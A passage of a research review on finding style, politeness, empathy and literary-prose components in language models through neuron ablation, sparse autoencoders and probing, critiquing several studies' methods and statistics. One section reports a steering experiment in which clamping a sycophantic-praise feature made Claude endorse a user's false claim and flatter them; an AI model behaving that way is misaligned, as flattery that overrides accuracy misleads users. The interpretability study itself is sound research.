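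The table shows what happened when Lai and colleagues switched off the neurons for the source style, the target style or both. The first number in each cell is the percentage of outputs that a classifier assigned to the target style. The number in brackets is perplexity, which is lower when GPT-2 assigns the text a higher probability. Lower values count as more fluent.

| Neurons off | Informal to formal | Formal to informal | Impolite to polite | Polite to impolite |
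|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 (92.5) | 11.2 (87.7) | 79.5 (105.4) | 14.8 (92.3) |
| Source style | 80.5 (104.2) | 13.6 (96.8) | 80.1 (127.3) | 19.4 (105.1) |
| Target style | 76.3 (113.1) | 8.5 (106.2) | 65.5 (136.1) | 9.3 (112.5) |
| Both | 78.4 (108.2) | 9.3 (100.8) | 73.5 (131.2) | 10.4 (108.6) |

Switching off the source-style neurons raised accuracy by 0.5 to 4.6 points but made the text less fluent every time. Lai and colleagues explain that the model strings together words in the target style even when they don't fit each other. They reduce the problem by comparing the model's predictions at the final layer with those a few layers earlier, and favouring words whose probability rises between them. With this addition, the method beat unmodified Llama on both accuracy and perplexity in all 12 directions.

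The last row of the table is the best evidence that the selected neurons affect style. With the target-style neurons already off, switching off the source-style neurons too raised accuracy again and made the text more fluent. General damage from removing more neurons would not have this effect. The source-style neurons therefore seem, on balance, to favour the source style. If most of them were depletion neurons, removing them should have strengthened that style.

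However, these neurons may favour the source style by helping the model copy. When asked to make polite sentences impolite, unmodified Llama returned 34% of them unchanged. The prompt contains the source sentence, so neurons that respond to its style are active while the model reads it. Switching them off may interfere with reading or copying the sentence without affecting how the model writes in that style. Switching them off only after the model has read the whole prompt would test this. The main comparisons also lack a random set of neurons as a control.

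Some of the successful rewrites change more than style. "It's hot, open the window" became "Do you mind if I open the window?", which is more polite but changes who opens the window. Negative-to-positive transfer turned a complaint about a dry slice into praise for a moist one. Later work has the same problem. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026) selects neurons for politeness, sentiment, toxicity and stance, and its stance experiment reverses the opinion in GPT's output partway through a sentence.

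Excluding shared neurons may also leave out the ones that matter most for writing. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that generation depends more on neurons whose activity stays stable when the script or word order changes than on neurons sensitive to those changes. If the same holds for style, the shared neurons would largely determine the text, and the neurons that distinguish two styles would only adjust it. That would fit the small gains in the table.

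### Melville's neurons in GPT-2

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, looked for neurons behind literary prose and reported that removing them often improves it. The literary text was Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener*, and the comparison text was an imitation of the same length by GPT-4. Enkhbayar ran both through GPT-2 Medium in chunks of 512 tokens and averaged each neuron's activation over each chunk. For every neuron in the last eight layers, the difference between the texts is

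d = (mean on Melville − mean on GPT-4) / standard deviation

Of 32,768 neurons, 27,122 differed significantly. Enkhbayar then switched off up to 50 high-ranking neurons in layer 21 while the model wrote. A style score rose from 0.793 to 0.997, which Enkhbayar interprets as a gap between neurons that recognise good prose and neurons that produce it. The paper's numbers are inconsistent with each other, though the result would be important if it were correct.

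The paper's text puts the largest effect size at about 1.4, in layer 18, but its tables put it at 3.12, in layer 21. The tables also contradict each other. One reports neurons with effects of 2.17, 2.34 and 2.41 in layers 16, 17 and 23. Another lists the 20 strongest neurons, with effects down to 2.15, but includes none from those layers. The neuron whose removal did the most damage, supposedly one of the top ten, is also missing from that list.

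The number of chunks is also impossible. Chunks of 512 tokens that overlap by 128 start 384 tokens apart, so the reported 156 chunks would need

512 + 155 × 384 = 60,032 tokens

from a story of 14,000 words, or more than four tokens per word. English prose usually needs about 1.3, which would give roughly 47 chunks. The count would make sense if the chunks started 128 tokens apart, since 156 of them would then cover 20,352 tokens. In that case, neighbouring chunks share three quarters of their text, and the significance test treats them as independent when there are only about 40 chunks' worth of separate text.

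Even if the count of 27,122 is right, it is weak evidence about style. It includes 83% of the neurons, so the search hasn't narrowed down where style is represented. The paper describes a strict threshold of about 10⁻⁸ to correct for testing so many neurons, but reports the number that pass p < 0.05. With 156 chunks on one side and 153 on the other, a difference of only 0.22 standard deviations passes that test, and two texts can easily differ this much because of vocabulary or subject.

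Memorisation is another problem. Given the first words of *Bartleby*, the unmodified model continued with "an interesting and somewhat singular set of men" and then the law-copyists, almost exactly as Melville does. GPT-2 had probably seen the story in training, but it cannot have seen an imitation by a model released years later. Some of the neurons may therefore respond to familiar text, regardless of its style. Removing them could change the score by disrupting the model's recall of the story, which would not show how the model composes literary prose.

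The style score combines the share of short words, sentence length and the density of commas, so a repetitive sentence such as "So it was, and so he sat, and so, as it was, he sat on" would score well. The evaluation used three prompts with continuations of 250 tokens, and the score changed erratically as more neurons were removed. Removing one neuron lowered it by 13.4%, removing two had no effect, and removing five lowered it by 8.0%. It rose only when ten or more were removed. In a separate test, removing neurons from four layers lowered the score by 20.7%.

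Strengthening neurons had much the same effect as removing them. When Enkhbayar multiplied by 2.5 the activations of the 20 neurons per layer most selective for Melville, all three components of the score increased (short words, sentence length and comma density). The two experiments did not use exactly the same neurons, but if both interventions raise the score, the score is a poor guide to what the neurons do. Enkhbayar concedes that it may not capture literary quality and that this may explain some of the odd results. Enkhbayar did not test random neurons for comparison.

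The distinction between responding to literary prose and producing it is still worth testing. One of Enkhbayar's three explanations is that some neurons detect literary features and then avoid them. The suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in the same architecture show that this is possible. A quick check requires no generated text. If W_U is the matrix that converts the final stream into a score for each token, then

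W_U w_out

shows approximately how much a neuron directly raises or lowers the score of every token. If the 50 neurons mostly lowered the scores of commas and short words, that would support Enkhbayar's explanation.

### Whether good prose has a measurable target

An experiment on "good prose" requires readers who broadly agree about which texts are good. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement about "slop", a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from an AI. They asked 19 people with expertise in writing, language and related fields to define the word, and sorted the answers into seven problems, including low density, irrelevance, poor structure and an unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then judged news articles and answers to search queries, and highlighted the faults.

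The editors often highlighted the same passages. In the news articles, 64% to 80% of the highlighted passages overlapped for each pair of editors. But they did not agree on which texts were slop overall. Their agreement was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs, where 0 is again chance. A measure less affected by how common the label is gave 0.07 to 0.21, which is still low. The editors could apparently find weak sentences without agreeing on how many make a text bad.

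GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini agreed with the editors no better than chance on which texts were slop. The models called 3 to 8% of the texts slop, while the editors called about a third slop. The best automatic measure, based on syntax, reached an AUROC of 0.68. The strongest predictors of the slop label included irrelevance, low density and tone, so a neuron that controlled only style could remove only some of the faults.

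Counting surface signs gives repeatable results, but it is unclear what the counts measure. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) scored 19,928 texts by 18 models on excess length, repeated openings, uniform paragraphs and a fixed list of stock constructions. They chose the weights for the four signs themselves, and none of the 500 random weightings they tried preserved the full ranking of the models. The scores barely correlated with visitors' votes on which texts were sloppier (r = −0.12), but the votes were too noisy to show whether the two are related.

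Studies that count commas could be misled, as Roongta and colleagues were by one of their own measures. They expected sloppy writing to have a less varied vocabulary, but dropped the measure because all 18 models had a more varied vocabulary than the human texts in every kind of writing they tested. They also found that a few texts can distort an average. Three very long replies out of 1,120 more than doubled one model's length score, and Enkhbayar's style score came from only three continuations.

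Resemblance to a particular author is a narrower and more practical target. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate GPT-2 model from scratch on the work of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. The method also attributed the 15th *Oz* book, originally credited to L. Frank Baum, to Ruth Plumly Thompson. Both wrote about Oz, so the setting alone can't explain that result.

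One could score a generated text by how much better the target author's model predicts it than the other authors' models do. As with authorship embeddings, the texts would need matching content. The score also wouldn't measure quality, since a perfect imitation of a dull author should get the highest score.

### A better experiment

Researchers could start with recent passages that the model cannot have memorised. For each passage, a person would write a plain version with the same content and about the same length. Because people would write both versions, this design avoids the human-versus-machine confound in the *Bartleby* study. The researchers would choose neurons using some of an author's books and test them on others. A claim about literary prose in general would need tests on new authors, and the statistics should treat each author as one observation, however many chunks of text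 there are.

They would then measure separately whether each neuron responds to the style and whether it helps produce it. A neuron responds to the style if it is more active on the original passages than on their plain versions. It helps produce the style if switching it off makes the author's next words less likely relative to the words in the plain version. Together, these measurements would identify neurons that respond to the style and promote it, neurons that respond to it and suppress it, and neurons that promote it without responding much to finished examples.

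When the model writes new text, switching off the promoting neurons should weaken the style, and strengthening them should intensify it. The suppressing neurons should have the reverse effects. For comparison, researchers would need many random sets of neurons from the same layers, with similar activity and output vectors of similar length, because removing a very active neuron probably does more damage than removing a less active one. They should choose the number of neurons in advance and intervene only while the model writes, so that it processes the prompt normally.

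Readers would see a passage by the author and two continuations, one from a model with the selected neurons switched off and one from a model with random neurons switched off, without knowing which is which. They would say which continuation is closer to the author's style and, separately, which is better written. Some pairs should consist of a real passage and its plain version, to check that readers can tell the difference. If readers truly favour one model's continuations 60% of the time, about 200 independent judgments would give an 80% chance of detecting this preference at the 5% significance level.

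## Sparse autoencoder features for style and empathy

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction represents. The methods described so far begin with a label, such as anger, understanding or Melville, whereas an SAE could reveal a component of warm writing that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers have found several SAE features with promising names, but there is little evidence that these features control the style or empathy of a whole passage.

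### Learning a dictionary

An SAE is a small network that researchers train separately from the language model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released that year. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, takes an activation x and computes a number for each feature i:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training determines the vector e_i and the number b_i. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions d_i:

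x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_F d_F

Here c is a fixed vector and F is the number of features. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1‖d_1‖ + f_2‖d_2‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term of the SAE training loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on feature activity, which favours describing each model activation with only a few features. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest feature activations.

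Suppose an activation has two numbers and the SAE has four features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Let each e_i equal the feature's direction, and let every b_i and c be zero. For an activation of (3, 4), the encoder computes 3, 4, −3 and −4, and ReLU turns the last two into zeros. The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4), so the error is zero and the penalty is 7λ. Training uses no labels for sympathy or pets. If we later find that the first feature is active on sympathetic texts and the second on texts about pets, this activation might come from a message of condolence about a dog's death.

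An SAE can have many more features than the activation has dimensions, which is necessary if the model stores its features in superposition. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained part, up to 35%, may include some aspects of style. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

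### How a feature gets its name

After training, a feature has only a number. Researchers name it by looking at the texts that activate it most, and they usually have a language model do this because there are too many features to review by hand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the basic procedure in *Position*. Researchers give a language model texts on which the feature is highly active and texts on which it is not, and ask it to propose a concept that only the first group shares. To test the name, they have a language model mark which of a further set of texts contain the concept, then measure how well these marks agree with the feature's activations.

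The test matters because the top texts may share more than one property. If a feature is most active on "I'm so sorry about your dog" and "I'm so sorry you lost him", it may respond to the topic of bereavement, the phrase "I'm so sorry" or a sympathetic manner. Other texts can distinguish these possibilities. "Pet crematoria reported higher sales last year" has the topic without the phrase or the manner. "I'm so sorry, we only have the blue ones left" has the phrase but is about a shop's stock. "You sat up with him all night, and he knew you were there" is sympathetic without the phrase, but it is also about bereavement, so the test would also need a sympathetic text on another topic, such as a lost job.

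### Empathy and praise in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* lists three features under sycophancy: one for empathy or "yeah, me too", one for sycophantic praise and one for sarcastic praise. The published examples for the empathy feature look like film dialogue. One character remarks on another's braces and gets the answer "I have braces, too". Other characters say that they are also orphans, also drink or are also Jewish. The examples vary in topic but share a manner of speaking, in which one character claims to be like another, often using the word "too".

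Hardly any of these speakers respond to what the other person feels, although saying "me too" can show understanding. In a reply to the message about the dog, this feature would probably be active on "I lost mine last year, too". There is no particular reason to expect it on "You must be going over those days and wondering what you missed", which shows more understanding.

The two praise features are more interesting for research on style, because similar words can express opposite attitudes. In one example of sycophantic praise, a servant tells his master that his wisdom is beyond question. In one example of sarcastic praise, a forum commenter regrets that somebody's massive intellect is going to waste there. The features seem to respond to the attitude behind the compliment. But one feature comes from a dictionary of 1 million features and the other from a dictionary of 34 million, so the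 examples don't show that a single SAE separates the two attitudes. The sycophantic examples are also all dialogue, while most of the sarcastic ones are forum comments, and a feature could partly be responding to this difference.

Templeton and colleagues tested the sycophantic praise feature by clamping it, or holding its activation at a chosen value while the model writes. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the model normally pointed out that the saying was old. With the feature clamped to five times its highest observed value, the model accepted the claim and called the user "an unmatched genius". As with the "loving" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's judgement changed along with its tone. The experiment shows that the feature can produce flattery at an unnaturally high strength, but it does not show whether ordinary flattery depends on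 the feature. The paper describes all three features as causal but gives a steering example only for this one, so it is unknown whether the empathy feature can make a reply more empathic.

### A public feature for compassion

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists a feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled "compassion and empathy". The feature is one of 131,072 in a dictionary for layer 27 and is active on 0.048% of tokens. The entry shows "No Known Activations" instead of example texts, so readers cannot check whether the label is based on articles about compassion, a phrase such as "my heart goes out to you" or a compassionate manner.

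The entry shows that the tokens the feature's direction most directly favours include "Crafting", "Mozilla" and fragments of program code, and none of their scores rises by more than 0.07. The feature does not directly make words of comfort more likely. It might still affect the text through the few layers that follow, for example by altering their attention. Clamping it while the model answers the message about the dog would be a quick way to test this. The label alone is not evidence that the feature has anything to do with empathic writing.

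### Features for writing a book

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) searched more systematically for features behind fiction. They trained a model with 14 billion weights to plan and then write a novel, using about 6,000 public-domain books. They then trained an SAE on the model's activations, with 82,944 features, 64 of them active per token.

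To avoid choosing the writing behaviours themselves, they had a language model propose labels for recurring patterns in 3,600 samples of the novelist's output. Merging duplicates left 1,632 labels. For each label, a language model marked the words that expressed it, and the researchers looked for features that were more active around those words than elsewhere. They also estimated each feature's influence on a choice between two possible next words:

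ΔJ ≈ f_i × ∂J/∂f_i

J is the score of a word that fits the behaviour, such as "conflict", minus the score of one that doesn't, such as "peace". A language model then renamed the candidate features based on the texts that activated them, often replacing a broad genre label with a more specific one.

The candidates also had to pass an intervention test, in which Zierstek and colleagues added a feature's direction to the stream at one position and measured how J changed. They then examined 408 stretches of text around the tested positions and discarded features that mostly responded to formatting or similar patterns. They kept six "mechanisms", five of them single features and one a family of related features. In the table, "support" is the average effect on J, and the last column is the share of stretches in which the effect had the expected sign.

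| Mechanism | Stretches | Support | Expected sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 24 | 0.847 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 24 | 0.527 | 83% |
| Investigation of a hidden truth | 32 | 0.142 | 62% |
| Survival at a cost | 64 | 0.138 | 61% |
| Secrets and the uncanny | 32 | 0.018 | 44% |
| Explanatory paragraphs | 216 | 0.016 | 53% |

A support of 0.847 multiplies the odds of the fitting word over the other word by e^0.847, or about 2.3. For the last two mechanisms, the factor is 1.02. A feature with no real effect would have the expected sign about half the time, and only the first two mechanisms show the expected sign clearly more often than that. The paper is unclear about what the scores measure, because it describes adding a feature's direction but defines support by what happens when the feature is removed.

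Nearly all the surviving features concern what happens in a story. The exception is the family for explanatory paragraphs, which comes closest to a style but has the weakest support, and Zierstek and colleagues say it does not behave like a single concept. But their test was unsuited to finding style because it used word pairs that differ in meaning, such as "danger" and "comfort" or "truth" and "routine". Pairs with roughly the same meaning, such as "died" and "perished", would be more informative, as would comparing the scores of a comma and a full stop where either could follow.

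### Single tokens and whole passages

An ordinary SAE describes one token at a time. With 64 active features per token, a 500-token reply produces 32,000 feature activations but no description of the reply as a whole. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports, as a drawback, that many features concern syntax or particular tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that SAEs often recover only token-specific, noisy or very local concepts, and proposes a type of SAE that uses the order of the text.

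Style and empathy usually depend on a whole passage. One short sentence does not show that a writer is terse, and a reply that opens with "I'm so sorry" can ignore everything the user said. A feature for terse prose could still be active at a single token, because attention brings in information about the preceding text. However, the SAE reconstructs each activation from only a few active features, and most of these may represent the current word and its grammatical role.

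Anthropic's update reports on a possible remedy, the turn-averaged SAE. It takes the average of the residual stream over all T tokens in one speaker's turn,

x̄ = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_T) / T

and learns to reconstruct this average instead of the individual activations. Details that vary from token to token tend to cancel out, while properties that persist throughout the turn remain. (Sofroniew and colleagues averaged over whole stories in much the same way to derive their emotion directions.) According to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), the full paper on the method, the training data contained about 1.58 million turns, compared with 266 million tokens for an ordinary SAE.

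The researchers trained both kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one test, an assistant was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. The most active features of the ordinary SAE were about numbers and arithmetic, whereas the top turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the two sets of features on more turns. It preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using those features, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones, which often revealed particular words in the turn.

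This trade-off might suit research on style, where the exact words matter less than the general manner. But Anthropic asks readers to treat the update like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. Both criteria concern how well the features describe text, so they don't show whether the features influence what the model writes.

Averaging also discards some of what makes a style recognisable. Suppose a sympathy direction has readings of 8, 0, 0 and 0 over the four sentences of one reply, and 2, 2, 2 and 2 over those of another. Both average 2, although the first reply opens with strong sympathy and then turns businesslike, while the second is gently sympathetic throughout. Averaging could also hide a writer's habit of alternating long and short sentences. It preserves topic just as well as manner, so a turn-averaged feature might stand for "kind replies about dead pets",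 with no separate feature for kindness.

### Split, absorbed and unstable features

The penalty on activity itself favors such combinations. In the example with four features, the condolence message at (3, 4) needed both the sympathy and the pet feature, with a total penalty of 7λ. A fifth feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) could reconstruct the same activation alone, with a value of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. The total penalty falls to 5λ only if the sympathy feature is inactive on messages about pets. Encoder weights of (1, −0.75) would make it inactive on this message, because 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0, but would still give 3 for a sympathetic text at (3, 0) that has nothing to do with pets.

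This is called feature absorption. The sympathy feature does not fire on condolences for pets, but its top examples would not show this. An experimenter who removed the feature to test whether the reply about the dog became colder would see no effect and might conclude that the model does not need sympathy features. In a larger dictionary, sympathy might also split into separate features for bereavement, illness and unemployment, with no general feature left.

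The penalty also makes active features read too low. If the true strength of a feature is 3 and its direction has length 1, the SAE minimises

(3 − f)² + λf

which gives f = 3 − λ/2, or 2.8 if λ is 0.4. Subtracting the feature's contribution from the stream would then leave 0.2 of it behind. SAEs that keep the K largest activations have no such penalty.

Two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn different features if their initial weights differ. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) proposes combining several SAEs because a single one captures only some of the available features. For a claim about empathy, a simple precaution would be to check that a similar feature appears in most training runs. A feature that appears in only one run might still be a useful direction, but there would be less reason to regard it as one of the model's own units.

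Unusual writing could also mislead a search for the features that distinguish an author. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that adding typing errors to a text activated spurious concepts in the middle layers of GPT-2, and that more of these concepts appeared as more words contained errors. If an author types carelessly, the search could return topics the author never mentions.

### What a feature does to the text

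As with neurons, a feature's effect on the output may not match what activates it, and a label based on the texts that activate it most describes only what activates it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, ranked in the top five by effect but only 70th by activity. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

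Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read a feature's role from the weights, without any example texts. They multiply the feature's encoder weights by the model's token vectors to find which input tokens tend to activate it. They multiply its rescaled decoder direction by the output matrix to find which next tokens it makes more likely. They call a feature "semantic" if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and vectors and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens.

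On the output side, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed this test. The exact share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median values of one layer, so it is much less informative than the effect of removing the features. Removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matching size.

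Many features influence the next layer's attention instead. Liu and Deng used the weights to identify features that should make a token attend to particular information or make later tokens attend to it. In the median case, removing features of the first kind changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as removing comparable features. Such a feature could matter for empathy by directing attention to "I thought it would pass" when the reply begins, even if it doesn't make any particular word more likely.

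A style feature would probably fail the semantic test. The warm reply about the dog contains "sorry", "him" and "gentle", which differ in both spelling and meaning, so a feature that made all three more likely would look incoherent. A feature that passes the test may still contribute to a style. For example, one in Gemma-2-9B makes "your" and its equivalents in other languages more likely, which might help make a text more personal. The weights are therefore a good way to check a proposed effect on particular words, but not to rule out an effect on style.

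### Finding features and using them

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. They cite two large evaluations in which the concepts were chosen in advance. In the first, which covered 113 classification tasks, including recognising happy tweets, classifiers based on an SAE did no better than those based on the model's original activations. In the second, which covered 500 concepts, simple methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did, and prompting and further training both steered the model better. One reason is that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation.

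On this view, someone who already wants angry or Shakespearean text has little reason to use an SAE. But in a few case studies, Templeton and colleagues had found that features often steered Claude successfully when vectors computed from a handful of positive and negative examples failed. They caution that larger samples might work better. In a 2024 update, Google DeepMind researchers used an SAE to break an existing anger vector for GPT-2 XL into features, and found a single feature that steered better than the whole vector. A vector for weddings gave mixed results, and its SAE reconstruction steered slightly worse than the original.

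Breaking a vector into features can also show what else the vector contains. If the "loving" direction consisted of one feature for affection and another for trust, researchers could add the first without the second and see whether the model would still disagree. However, ReLU doesn't allow negative amounts of a feature, so a vector that makes prose warmer partly by removing doubt would need a separate feature for the absence of doubt.

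For empathy, the most promising use of SAEs is to find the features that distinguish replies that made people feel understood from equally warm replies to the same messages that didn't. Peng and colleagues similarly describe using SAE features to generate hypotheses about what makes readers engage with news headlines. Comparing the replies might reveal features for mentioning a detail from the user's message or for leaving out advice, which none of the labelled datasets were designed to capture.

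The candidates would then need a test on whole replies. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) describes a suitable intervention, which subtracts the contributions of a chosen set S of features from the stream at every token:

x′ = x − Σ f_i d_i, for all i in S

This leaves in place everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Removing a whole set of features would also reduce the problem of split and absorbed features, provided the set included the narrower ones. The people who sent the messages could compare the replies with those from a model that had lost equally active features chosen at random, and say which made them feel better understood.

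## The case for localisation, premise by premise

The experiments on warm, angry and literary writing supply parts of a single argument, which has six premises:

1. The way of writing is one definite property.
2. A probe can read it off the activations.
3. What the probe reads is that property and not something that merely accompanies it.
4. The model uses it when it writes.
5. A few components carry it.
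6. The same components carry it for other prompts and in other models.

If all six premises are true, those components are responsible for the writing. But even if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be only about 26%. Most of the objections come from research on grammar and factual knowledge, where it is easier to check whether a model is right.

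### One property or an average of several

The best general reason to expect definite properties comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and prove that under certain conditions there is only one efficient dictionary. Any smaller dictionary that described every activation exactly would need at least twice as many features for some texts. The theory predicts that small SAEs find the most common features and that larger ones keep them. About 70% of the features in a 4,000-feature SAE reappeared in all five larger ones, which had up to 131,000 features. Some broad features disappeared in larger SAEs and came back in still larger ones, so a general sympathy feature that had split into bereavement and illness might also return.

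The tests used embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for search or comparison and do not generate text. The proof also requires features to occur in a wide variety of combinations. Even if models have definite features, warmth may not be one of them.

The usual method, taking a difference of means, can't settle this because it gives a direction whether or not a single property lies behind it. Suppose two pairs of warm and flat texts have activation differences of (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with that average. Differences of (4, 8) and (4, −8) have the same average, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it, so the average describes neither pair well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering worked better when the individual differences were closer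 in direction to their average, and when the two groups of activations were clearly separated.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* found that the size of the gap between the means did not matter. This need not conflict with the second finding, because separation also depends on the spread within each group. A gap of 4 separates two groups whose members vary by 1 but hardly separates groups whose members vary by 10. For empathy, where the three EPITOME directions are nearly perpendicular, it would be useful to publish the agreement between pairs with every vector.

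### What a probe's accuracy is worth

A high probe score can mean little, even though the second premise looks like the safest of the six because probes for emotion and empathy often score close to 100%. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an early language model. They gave every word one of 45 tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

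| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe can learn almost anything, so its success with real grammar is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change where a property appears to be located. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

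Selectivity also has a weakness, because the random-tag control partly measures the model, not just the probe. Each random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the activations contain. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. Barez and colleagues therefore treat low selectivity as a sign that one can't tell what the probe exploited, not as proof that the property is absent.

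More recent controls test for a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier activations worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and retrained the probes. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model.

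The same control would work for warmth. Suppose half the replies are about dead pets and half are about parking, and that 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are warm. A probe that detects only the topic scores 80%. Shuffling the labels within each topic doesn't change the share of warm replies in that topic, so this probe would still score about 80% on the shuffled labels. If another probe scored 85% on the real labels, only five points would come from anything other than topic.

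### A direction with several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to name neurons in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, by finding the sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event. Those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a bag or a pocket.

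Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of the neurons and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of sets of ten random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that similar sentences lie close together in activation space, so the ten furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours. Sentences from different sources occupy different regions, so the pattern changes with the source.

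A direction for warmth could therefore track sympathy in Reddit comments and something else in letters or novels. Two teams found emotion neurons in different layers of the same Llama model, which may be an example of this problem. Steering does not remove it, as the "loving" direction in Claude showed.

One remedy is to repeat the search on several kinds of text. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg did this with SAEs and found that any two of five training collections shared 26 to 59% of their features. Principal components mostly had no matches, and no two collections shared more than 15% of them. Some directions therefore recur when the texts change, but a researcher has to show that the one called warmth does.

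### Present but unused

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested in *Amnesic Probing* whether BERT uses the information that a probe can read. They trained a linear probe on BERT's last layer, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

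| Information removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT clearly relied on parts of speech. The result for grammatical relations is less informative than the large drop suggests, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions and removing 738 of them at random did nearly as much damage. Removing information about phrase boundaries did no harm, even though a probe could detect them well.

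Phrase boundaries have become a standard example of information that a model holds but doesn't use, but in the test behind that example, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than the drop from random removal. They also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Similarly, an experimenter who removes information about the user's sadness just before the reply could be too late, if the network has already used it to select a tone.

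The best support for the fourth premise is an ablation that changes the text, such as the one that lowered Gemma's classifier score for understanding. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, since it may have been too weak. Jisun checked for this by measuring how similar the replies were with and without steering. In Qwen, the affective direction reduced similarity to 0.78, compared with 0.94 for a random direction, although the random vectors were shorter. In Llama, at the layer selected with the control for surface features, similarity fell only to 0.90, so the lack of a gain in empathy there is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

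### How few components, and what replaces them

A model's verdict on whether a statement is true can depend heavily on one or two neurons. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used pairs of statements that differ in one detail, which makes one true and the other false. They found one such neuron in Llama and two each in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Giving these neurons the activations from the opposite statement reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 53 to 57%.

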